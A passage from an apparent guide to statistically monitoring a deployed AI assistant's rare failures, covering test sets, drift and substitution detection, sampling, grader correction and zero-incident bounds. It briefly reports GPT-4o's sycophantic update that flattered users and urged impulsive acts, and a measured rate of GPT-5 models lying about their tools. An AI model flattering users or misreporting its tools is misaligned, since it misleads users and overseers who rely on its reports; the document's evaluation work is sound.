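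Two routine checks help to separate these causes. The first is a frozen test set, a fixed collection of prompts that the company runs again each quarter. Customers can't affect the result because the prompts never change. The company stores copies of the order records the prompts refer to, so that the assistant faces the same situation each time, and repeats each prompt because replies vary. It should also keep the old replies and have a single grader mark old and new together, so that a change of grader isn't mistaken for a change in the assistant.

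The second check is to regrade last quarter's sample with the current grader. If the old grader found six leaks in those 6,000 conversations and the current one finds eleven, the difference comes from the graders, because the conversations are identical. The reviewers should then compare this quarter's count with eleven.

| Frozen test set, marked by one grader | Last quarter's sample, marked again | Leading suspect |
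|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | Users |
| Change | No change | Model, or another part of the system |
| No change | Change | Grader |
| Change | Change | System and grader, possibly users as well |

The top row is the least certain, since the system may have changed in a way the test set doesn't cover. Causes can also interact. If a new model is more talkative, customers may start telling it more, and both changes will affect the leak rate. Williams and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of OpenAI's prompt edits from those of changes in what ChatGPT users asked. Replaying a fixed set of prompts after every edit would have helped to separate them.

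A frozen test set can also require far fewer conversations than random sampling if the company fills it with difficult cases. If the assistant fails 10% of them, about 200 independent test conversations a quarter are enough to detect a doubling to 20% with 80% power, whereas detecting a doubling from 0.1% takes 23,500 ordinary conversations. The company still needs the random sample to measure how a change in the system affected customers, because they rarely send messages as difficult as those in the test set.

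Test sets also become outdated. A test set written in 2025 does not cover a refund tool added in 2026, and a supplier may train later models on prompts that have become public. The company can add new prompts each year, keep running the old ones, and report the two sets of results separately so that the old series stays comparable from year to year.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update, April 2025

A company can have many baselines and still lack one for the behaviour that goes wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

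OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the behaviour was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI had compared it with the existing model. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, so it had no measurement to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

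OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that each looked beneficial alone had combined to cause the problem. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. A company that used customer satisfaction as its baseline could therefore have mistaken the deterioration for an improvement.

An episode this short would barely have changed a quarterly rate. Suppose the customer-service assistant's leak rate rose from 0.1% to 0.4% for five days and then returned to normal. The 90-day average would be 0.117%, and reviewers would expect seven leaks in their sample instead of six. OpenAI caught its problem within days because it was watching early use and user feedback. It has since said it will add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and hold back launches over behavioural problems, even when A/B tests look good.

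### Anthropic's infrastructure faults, August and September 2025

Quality can also fall without a new model release. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions. The other exposed a compiler bug that could remove the most likely next word from consideration.

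Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback and opened an investigation only late in the month. Its evaluations didn't detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't suggest a single cause.

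A customer's configuration record would have looked normal because the model's name stayed the same. A frozen test set might also have missed the first fault. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, a run of 200 independent test requests would include one or two misrouted requests on average, and about one run in five would include none. Even a misrouted request could get a passable answer. At the 16% peak, the same run would include about 32 misrouted requests.

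The size of a problem can also look very different when counted by users instead of requests. The routing error affected only a small share of requests for most of August, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Two companies using the same model could therefore have been affected to quite different degrees, so a baseline should record where the model runs as well as which model it is.

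By the time it published the account, Anthropic had developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones. It said it would keep improving them and start running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. Like OpenAI's, this is the company's own account of its failure, including its statement that it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load.

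### Changes the supplier doesn't announce

OpenAI expected the April update to have a subtle effect, so it didn't proactively announce it. Suppliers may also swap in a cheaper model, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution. In 2025 and 2026, researchers developed several ways for customers to detect such changes from outside.

The most sensitive methods use log probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. Some suppliers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token back, and recorded the log probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers compared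 averages.

Researchers checked 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular supplier, every hour for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 hourly readings with the previous 24 and flagged only very large jumps. This produced 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they tracked. They had no independent record of what had changed. When they asked four suppliers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't answer and two declined to give details. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many suppliers, returned log probabilities.

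In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) removed that last restriction with a method that needs only the model's text output. It relies on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. At temperature zero a model should always pick the most likely token, but for some prompts two tokens are so nearly tied that the first word of the reply still varies. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so one of the two words stops appearing.

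The researchers found such prompts on 53 inexpensive endpoints, stored 50 replies to each prompt as a reference, and sampled three more every day for 23 days. Eight endpoints showed a lasting change. The supplier Together AI confirmed one of these changes in its public changelog, which records that on 29 January it redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year on average. A wider search found usable prompts on 73% to 78% of 131 endpoints, so the method won't work on every endpoint.

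The log-probability study used the previous day as its baseline, which works for detecting an abrupt replacement but could miss a series of small adjustments. The 2026 study compared every day with a fixed reference, so small adjustments could add up until they crossed its threshold.

A company can also check for changes using text it already has. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features of text from two periods, using a standard statistical test of whether two sets of measurements come from the same distribution. The test is less able to detect a change if the model changes while the second set is still being collected. In live conversations, customers' questions also affect the replies, so the test would work better on replies to frozen prompts.

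Partial substitution, in which the supplier sends only some requests to a cheaper model, is harder to detect. A supplier could also recognise test questions and answer those with the advertised model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore describes a test designed to use prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest suppliers use different settings, which shift all the replies together, so the method adjusts for that shift and then counts the replies that still look out of place. When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 simulated scenarios. It raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on 26 apparently honest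 endpoints. In one scenario, an older release of the same model answered a tenth of the requests, and the method never detected it, even with 400 requests. The method also requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, so customers can't use it on a closed model.

For the customer-service company, an alarm from any of these methods is a reason to run the frozen test set that day and note the date in the logs. The alarm isn't evidence that leaks have increased, because these methods also react to changes that make no practical difference to customers.

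### When to reset

Each kind of baseline needs its own rule for resetting, and the company should write the rules down before it sees the results.

| Baseline | Good reason to reset | Bad reason to reset |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards | The law, a contract or the system's impact level changes | A safeguard turns out to be expensive |
| Recorded configuration | The company approves and tests a change | Somebody finds a difference that nobody can explain |
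| Measured distribution | The assistant gets a new model, tool or purpose | Behaviour has gradually moved away from the original |
| Previous period's rate | A new period begins, or the grader changes | The last quarter was unusually bad |
| Acceptance threshold | Management learns more about the harm a leak causes | The assistant exceeded the limit |

When the supplier replaces the model, the company should run the old and new versions on the frozen test set together, if the supplier temporarily keeps both available. The new model's results then become the baseline for detecting later drift. The company should still keep the old results, because without them a series of replacements could hide a deterioration, just as a series of quarterly comparisons can. CM-2(3), an extension of the configuration control, requires organisations to keep earlier configurations so that they can return to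 them, and it makes sense to keep earlier measurements of behaviour as well.

Resetting the baseline for a new model shouldn't change the acceptance threshold. If the new model leaks twice as often as the old one, its first quarter will show no drift, because the company has no earlier results from that model for comparison. The threshold still applies from the model's first day, since a leak harms a customer just as much whichever model caused it.

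## How does a sample of the period's activity become a rate?

The alarms and thresholds of a quarterly review all use rates, so the reviewers have to turn the conversations they read into a rate. They choose what to count, list the records, draw a sample, grade it, calculate an estimate and work out how far off it could be.

### What to count

An assessment needs a unit, the thing that either shows the failure or doesn't. For a chat assistant, it could be a single reply, a conversation or a customer. Suppose the company's 600,000 customers have five conversations each, making 3,000,000 in total. Every conversation contains eight replies, and 3,000 of the conversations contain one leaking reply each.

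| Unit | Total in the quarter | Number with a leak | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 24,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.0125% |
| Conversation | 3,000,000 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| Customer | 600,000 | Up to 3,000 | Up to 0.5% |

All three rates describe the same leaks, though the largest is up to 40 times the smallest. An engineer comparing two models can use the rate per reply, and whoever has to send the notifications can use the rate per customer. The company in this example uses the rate per conversation.

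For an agent, the whole task is often the most useful unit, because one unsafe step can spoil it. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls. If one call in 10,000 were unsafe, and calls failed independently of each other, about 2% of tasks with 200 calls would contain an unsafe call.

Platforms that show the same item to many people can also base the rate on views. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Its rate is the share of all views that went to content breaking a given rule, so an item that a million people saw counts a million times as much as one that a single person saw.

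A small difference in how researchers pick messages may also change the result. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) compares two measurements of the share of ChatGPT messages that seek information. A 2025 paper by OpenAI and Harvard researchers sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations and found a share of 14% in July 2024 and 24% a year later. OpenAI's newer series samples a million messages a month and uses the same classifier prompts, but shows a rise only from 16.7% to 18.3%. OpenAI has not explained the gap, but sampling one message per conversation gives long and short conversations equal weight, which could explain part of it.

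### Listing the records and drawing from them

The reviewers next compile the sampling frame and compare it with the population. The frame may omit conversations or include extra records. For example, the logs include staff tests of the assistant as well as customer conversations, and a dropped connection can split one conversation into two records, which doubles its chance of selection.

Legal and technical limits also affect which conversations are on the list. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, employees' chats, business accounts, programming tools and any conversation with a file attached. They say their rates best represent this filtered traffic. If attached files make a model more likely to misbehave, those rates are too low for ChatGPT as a whole.

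The draw should involve no human judgement. A simple method is to give every record a random number and keep the 6,000 records with the smallest numbers. Pinterest uses a version that processes records as they arrive, so its computers never have to hold the full list. The company being assessed can do the same each week, and it should store the random numbers so that a second team can confirm that nobody swapped an awkward conversation for a harmless one.

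### Random, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a simple random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, so the share of conversations with leaks in the sample is a direct estimate of the share in the quarter. But reviewers spend most of their time reading conversations that were very unlikely to leak anything.

A stratified sample divides the records into groups first and draws from each. Suppose the assistant opened an order record in 300,000 conversations and not in the other 2,700,000. The reviewers read 3,000 from each group and find 21 leaks in the first and one in the second. The raw share, 22 in 6,000 or 0.37%, is far too high, because half the sample came from the riskiest tenth of the conversations. To recover the overall rate, they weight each group's rate by its share of the quarter:

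(0.1 × 21/3,000) + (0.9 × 1/3,000) = 0.07% + 0.03% = 0.1%

Each conversation they read from the order group represents 100 in the quarter, and each of the others they read represents 900. The 22 leaks, 21 from the order group and one from the others, therefore represent 2,100 + 900 = 3,000.

This design is more precise than a simple random sample of the same size, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.034 percentage points instead of 0.041. The gain is modest because the estimate depends heavily on the one leak found in the low-risk group. If the reviewers had found two there, the estimate would have risen to 0.13%.

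Dobi and colleagues extend the idea by giving every item its own chance of selection, roughly in proportion to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. They then weight each graded item in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, so sampling risky items more often does not inflate the rate. The risk score plays no part in judging whether an item breaks the rules. A small constant in the formula keeps every item's chance above zero, because weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of selection.

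Over a year of daily runs in three policy areas, 6 to 11.4 times as many sampled items broke the rules as when Pinterest sampled by views alone. Heavier weighting helps only up to a point, though. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues multiplied each item's views by its risk score, which narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Squaring the score first narrowed it by roughly another 15%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. With the fourth power, a few low-scoring items carry enormous weights, so the estimate changes sharply depending on whether the sample includes one.

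They also simulated a risk score that had become much worse at separating harmful items from harmless ones. The interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the right value. A poor risk score therefore makes the estimated rate less precise but doesn't bias it, provided the reviewers know each item's chance of selection. The same principle underlies importance sampling, a family of methods for much rarer failures.

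### Why flagged cases alone cannot give a prevalence

Many companies already review the conversations that a filter flags or a customer complains about. Suppose the filter flags 2,000 of the quarter's 3 million conversations, and reviewers read them all and confirm leaks in 1,200. At least 1,200 conversations therefore contained leaks, but the reviewers can't calculate the prevalence because they have read none of the other 2,998,000, which might contain no leaks or 10,000.

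Flag counts can also change when the assistant's behavior does not, for example when an engineer makes the filter stricter and the number of confirmed leaks rises. Complaints are no more reliable. Dobi and colleagues point out that people under-report many harms, that some users want the forbidden content and so never report it, and that rare categories produce too few reports to track. Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

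Reviewers can correct for this by treating the flagged conversations as one group in a stratified sample. If they also read 6,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations and find four leaks, those four represent about 2,000 leaks among all the unflagged conversations. Adding the leaks from the flagged group brings the total to about 3,200, or 0.11% of all conversations, so the estimate still uses the flagged cases they read.

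### The interval around 0.1%

This example assumes for now that the readers of the simple random sample make no mistakes. They find six leaks in 6,000 conversations, a sample rate of 0.1%, which scales up to 3,000 leaks in the quarter.

A confidence interval gives the range of prevalences that fit the sample reasonably well. The exact method, which uses the binomial distribution, finds each end separately. If the true prevalence were at the lower end, a sample of 6,000 would contain six or more leaks only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, the sample would contain six or fewer only 2.5% of the time. For six leaks, those ends are about 0.04% and 0.22%, or roughly 1,100 to 6,500 conversations in the quarter. The company can't narrow that range much using this sample alone.

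The one-sided upper bound is about 0.20%, or 5,900 conversations. It is slightly lower than the top of this interval because it allows the whole 5% chance of error on one side. A company that cares only whether the rate exceeds a limit should compare this bound with the limit. The sample rate of one leak in 1,000 equals the limit, and the data are not enough to tell which side the true rate is on.

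A common shortcut is to take the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Here that gives 0.02% to 0.18%, which is too low at both ends. The shortcut works well when the sample contains many failures, but six is too few.

Precision depends on how many conversations the reviewers read and hardly at all on how many the assistant handled. If the assistant had handled 30,000,000 conversations instead of 3,000,000, the interval for the rate would be practically the same. If the reviewers had read four times as many conversations and found 24 leaks in 24,000, the interval would run from about 0.06% to 0.15%, roughly half as wide.

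### When the sample comes in groups

The exact interval assumes that the reviewers drew conversations one by one. They might find it easier to draw 1,200 customers and read all five conversations of each, since they would have to learn each customer's history only once. Those 6,000 conversations carry less information than 6,000 drawn one by one if conversations with the same customer tend to have the same outcome. For instance, if the order database has merged two people's accounts, the assistant may leak data every time either of them asks about a parcel.

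Statisticians measure this tendency with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 when a customer's conversations are no more alike than anyone else's and 1 when they always match. At ρ = 0.2, a customer who has seen one leak has about a 20% chance of seeing one in any other conversation, against 0.1% for customers in general. The loss of information is the design effect. For m conversations per customer, the formula is:

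design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8

Dividing 6,000 by 1.8 gives an effective sample size of about 3,300. At the same 0.1% rate, the interval widens to roughly 0.02% to 0.28%, or 700 to 8,300 conversations. Ignoring the grouping would make the reported range much too narrow.

Six leaks are too few to estimate ρ well, so the company would have to borrow a value from earlier reviews or try several values. It could avoid the problem by drawing individual conversations from the whole list, since few customers would then appear in the sample twice. Reading whole histories is still useful because a reader who sees the same stranger's address in three conversations will probably suspect that accounts have been merged.

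### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

So far we have assumed that the reviewers found every leak in the sample and flagged nothing harmless. In practice, both people and model graders miss real leaks and flag harmless conversations. Suppose the company's model grader has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags four in five real leaks, and a specificity of 99.9%, so it wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless conversations.

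The share it flags combines the leaks it catches with its false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − rate)

Solving this for the rate gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader flags 18 of the 6,000 conversations, or 0.3%, the formula gives a rate of (0.003 − 0.001) / 0.799, or 0.25%. At that rate, the sample contains 15 real leaks. The grader flags 12 of them and about six of the 5,985 harmless conversations, matching the 18 flagged.

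If the grader flags only six conversations, or 0.1%, the corrected rate is zero, because a grader this accurate would flag about six harmless conversations even if the assistant never leaked. Six leaks found by careful people suggested 3,000 in the quarter, but six flags from this grader might all be false alarms. With fewer than six flags, the formula gives a negative rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) would raise that rate to zero, and it likewise limits intervals to the possible range.

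When failures are rare, the grader's specificity matters far more than its sensitivity. The table holds the number of flags at 18 and varies one property of the grader at a time.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100% | 0.38% |
| 80% | 99.9% | 0.25% |
| 80% | 99.8% | 0.13% |
| 80% | 99.7% | 0% |
| 70% | 99.9% | 0.29% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.22% |

At a specificity of 99.7%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. Dobi and colleagues make the same point about Pinterest. When 0.1% of views are violations and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, about half of its flags are mistakes. They therefore tune their grader's instructions mainly to avoid false alarms, and treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until specialists have looked at the items behind it.

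### How well does anyone know the grader?

The company estimates its grader's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of conversations that careful people have also graded. Lee and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both this set and the main sample. Suppose the grader catches 40 of 50 known leaks and flags five of 5,000 harmless conversations. With 18 flags in the main sample, the corrected rate is 0.25%, and the interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.50%. With six flags, the corrected rate is zero, but the interval extends to about 0.18%, so there could still be more than 5,000 leaks.

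A small calibration set is nearly useless here. If the grader flagged none of 200 harmless conversations, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%, much higher than any leak rate in this example. Lee and colleagues propose first grading a small pilot set of harmless conversations and another of known leaks, then devoting the remaining effort to whichever kind narrows the interval most. For the company, that is the harmless conversations, which contribute about ten times as much uncertainty as the known leaks.

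The source of the known leaks also matters. A random sample of 6,000 yields only a handful of leaks, so the company would be tempted to take its 50 from customers' complaints, which probably involve the most obvious ones. If the grader catches 80% of those but only 40% of leaks in general, the corrected rate for 18 flags should be 0.50%, not 0.25%. Dobi and colleagues warn against validation sets chosen for convenience and draw their validation items from the same random sample as the measurement.

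Lee and colleagues show that the formula still works when the calibration set contains a different mix of good and bad items from the main sample. This property is needed to use a calibration set in which 50 of 5,050 conversations leak. It holds only if the grader's mistakes depend solely on whether an item is a failure, not on how subtle the item is or which model wrote it.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. He had two models answer hard multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro set and had other models grade the answers. He summarised each grader by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. A perfect grader scores 1 and a grader that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 on answers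 from Gemma 3, and the interval for the second score included zero.

When Fiedler used one model's calibration to correct the results for both, a corrected comparison in the worse of his two subjects ranked the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. In simulations, correction made the comparison worse when the models' J values differed enough. The customer-service company faces this problem whenever its supplier replaces the model. A grader that detected leaks in the old model's terse replies may miss them in the new model's long paragraphs, so the company should grade a new calibration set before it corrects the new model's rate. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J, with its interval, alongside any corrected result.

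Other estimators are more precise. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the Rogan–Gladen formula with alternatives, including PPI++. PPI++ starts from the failure rate that people found in a calibration set and adjusts it by the difference between the share the grader flagged in that set and the share it flagged in the main sample. According to Fiedler, PPI++ is more efficient and works better with a weak grader, but it needs calibration labels from the particular model under review. Lee and colleagues found that such methods can become biased when the calibration set doesn't resemble the main sample, so they prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula.

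Correcting the measured rate isn't always worthwhile. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate, and Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the formula once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. By that rule, the company with the 18 flagged conversations should certainly correct its rate, because its grader's false-alarm rate is a third of the flagged share. Having people reread those conversations would be better still, since it takes about an hour and removes most of the false alarms. The company would then need to estimate only how many leaks the grader missed. For failures this rare, checking every flag by hand takes little time, though Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human-checked monitoring as an open question.

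### The quarter that ended and the rate that carries on

The interval from 0.04% to 0.22% estimates the leak rate for a quarter that has ended. The quarter's 3,000,000 conversations contain a fixed number of leaks, and a company that read them all without mistakes would know that number exactly, with no sampling uncertainty.

Management usually wants to know how prone the assistant is to leaking. This underlying rate might carry on into the next quarter, and even a complete count of leaks only estimates it. Suppose the company also runs a small trial with business customers, who hold 2,000 conversations in the quarter, and its reviewers read them all and find two leaks. The trial's leak rate is exactly 0.1%, but an assistant with an underlying rate of 0.02% or 0.3% would also sometimes leak twice in 2,000 conversations. If we treat the conversations as independent, each with the same chance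 of a leak, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.36%.

Even that interval accounts only for chance. It assumes that next quarter's customers, model and instructions resemble this quarter's, and if they don't, a prediction from even a large sample can be badly wrong. In about 200,000 conversations, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 lied about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies, with a range of roughly 54 to 77 from chance alone. For its successor, GPT-5.4, they measured 207 per 100,000. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour they tracked, 11 changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between the two models.

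Last period's rate can still be a difficult forecast to improve on. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer messages from old conversations and used the results to predict how often it would misbehave after release. The simulation was closer than GPT-5.2's rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but no more accurate on average. They describe their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled, and a company that projects its leak rate into the next quarter should state the same condition.

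### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

Companies seldom publish how often something goes wrong in their own products. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) is one of the best-known exceptions. It estimates, in two units, how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress.

| Possible signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
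|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

In the middle row, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some users fall into more than one row, so the rows don't add up to a total. The users' column covers one week, but OpenAI didn't say which week or weeks it measured.

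OpenAI called these figures initial estimates that may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change, and said future measurements may not be comparable. It also acknowledged that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on such low rates, and that it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of the real cases. It published no sample size, interval or grader error rates with the figures.

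Those omissions matter because if OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, it would produce the whole 0.01% for psychosis and mania without a single real case. The true rate could still be above zero, since OpenAI may have checked its flags and the detector also misses cases. But readers can't tell whether the right figure is half the published one or double it. The number of people is large either way. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, and 0.15% of that is at least 1.2 million.

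The rates describe ChatGPT's users, not the quality of its answers. OpenAI reported quality in ordinary use only as relative changes, such as an estimated 65% fall in responses that broke its guidelines in self-harm conversations. It also reported that the new GPT-5 model complied with its guidelines in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty, so the remaining 9% is not a failure rate in ordinary use. The standard for a good answer is also uncertain, since clinicians who rated the same responses agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

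Anthropic has since published a comparable measurement for Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations, which Anthropic says it collected over one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. That is some 1,150 conversations, enough to keep chance error to about 6% either way, so any serious error would come from the grading or the sampling frame. The Decoder reports that at ChatGPT's scale the measured rates would mean about 76,000 such conversations a day, but this assumes that people use ChatGPT and Claude in the same way.

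The nearest later figures from OpenAI come from Williams and colleagues, who measured GPT-5.4 from 12 to 26 March 2026. The model gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies, reinforced delusional or manic beliefs in 5.2, and encouraged harmful emotional dependence in 32.1. The last rate, 0.032%, counts replies in which ChatGPT encouraged dependence, so it measures something different from October's nearly identical 0.03%, which counts messages in which users seemed emotionally attached to ChatGPT.

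## What does a period with no recorded incidents show?

Suppose reviewers read 6,000 of this quarter's 3,000,000 conversations and find no leak. Scaling up the sample rate gives an estimate of zero leaks, but the assistant may have leaked details hundreds of times in conversations nobody read. A short formula gives the largest plausible number of leaks. It assumes that the reviewers would recognise any leak they read and that the logs are complete, and either assumption can be wrong.

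### The rule of three

If p is the share of conversations that contain a leak, one randomly chosen conversation is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n conversations in a sample are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would turn up only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3, and:

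p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand presented to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), urged surgeons to remember it whenever a colleague reports an operation with no complications. They recommend it for more than 30 cases. With only ten cases, the rule gives 30%, but the exact answer is 26%.

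If the reviewers find no leaks in 6,000 conversations, the upper bound is 0.05%, or about 1,500 conversations in the quarter. That is still about one-fourth of the bound when they found six leaks, which was about 5,900 conversations. The next table shows how often the reviewers would miss every leak, given the true number of leaks.

| Leaks in the quarter | Leak rate | Chance that 6,000 conversations include none |
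|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 94% |
| 300 | 1 in 10,000 | 55% |
| 600 | 1 in 5,000 | 30% |
| 1,500 | 1 in 2,000 | 5% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |

An assistant that leaked 300 times would more often than not get a clean review.

The bound rises if the reading missed some leaks or if the conversations were not independent. If a grader that catches 80% of leaks read the conversations, the company has to divide the bound by 0.8, which gives about 1,900 conversations. If the reviewers read the full histories of 1,200 customers, and leaks cluster by customer as strongly as in the earlier example, the 6,000 conversations count as about 3,300 independent ones and the bound is about 2,700.

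Reviewers can also make the bound too high by adding up the bounds for separate kinds of failure. Suppose they look for ten kinds of failure in the same 6,000 conversations and find none. Each kind has a bound of 0.05%, and adding the ten gives 0.5%, or 15,000 conversations. The bound for all ten together is still 0.05%, because no conversation in the sample showed any of them and the rule applies equally to "any failure on the list". *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns in general terms that combining several such bounds compounds their pessimism.

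### What it takes to show one in a million

The same rule gives the number of clean reviews needed to support a claim. To show with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below one in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 clean conversations. To show that it is below one in a million, the company needs about 3,000,000, as many as the assistant handles in the quarter. Reading them at two minutes each would take 100,000 hours. At the present rate of 6,000 reviews a quarter, it would take 125 years, and the assistant would have to stay the same throughout.

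Even a good assistant would probably fail such a test. If its true leak rate were exactly one in a million, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 3,000,000 conversations without a leak. It would need a rate of about one in 4.3 million to have a 50% chance of passing. A single leak would raise the number of conversations required to about 4.7 million.

An assessor can combine quarters with no recorded incidents as long as the system stays the same. Four such quarters give 24,000 sampled conversations and lower the bound to 0.0125%, or 375 conversations a quarter. If the supplier replaced the model halfway through the year, only the two quarters since then count towards the new model's bound.

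### Will the next quarter be clean too?

The company needs a Bayesian calculation to get the probability of a leak next quarter, because the rule of three doesn't give it. The calculation starts with a prior, meaning how likely each possible leak rate seemed before anyone looked at the evidence, and then updates it with that evidence.

Suppose, generously, that the company has checked all 3,000,000 conversations without a mistake and found no leak. Suppose too that it began with a uniform prior, under which every leak rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Averaged over all those rates, the probability of n clean conversations is 1/(n + 1), and the probability of n + m clean conversations is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next m conversations are clean when the first n were:

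(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If n and m are both 3,000,000, the chance of at least one leak in the next quarter is almost exactly one half, even after a quarter with no leaks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the same result for running time in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. To an observer who knew nothing about it beforehand, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000.

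With the ordinary sample of 6,000 clean conversations, the same formula gives a 0.2% chance that all 3,000,000 conversations next quarter will be clean. All these forecasts also assume that next quarter's customers and attackers behave like this quarter's.

The even chance depends heavily on the prior. Statisticians often describe a prior using a beta distribution with two settings, *a* and *b*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) interprets these settings as equivalent to having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* cases. The table applies four such priors to the same quarter of 3,000,000 conversations with no recorded incidents.

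| Belief before the quarter | a | b | Chance of at least one leak next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 29% |
| Good record, worth about one leak in 27,000,000 conversations | 1 | 27,000,000 | 9% |
| Poor record, worth about four leaks in 3,000,000 | 4 | 3,000,000 | 80% |

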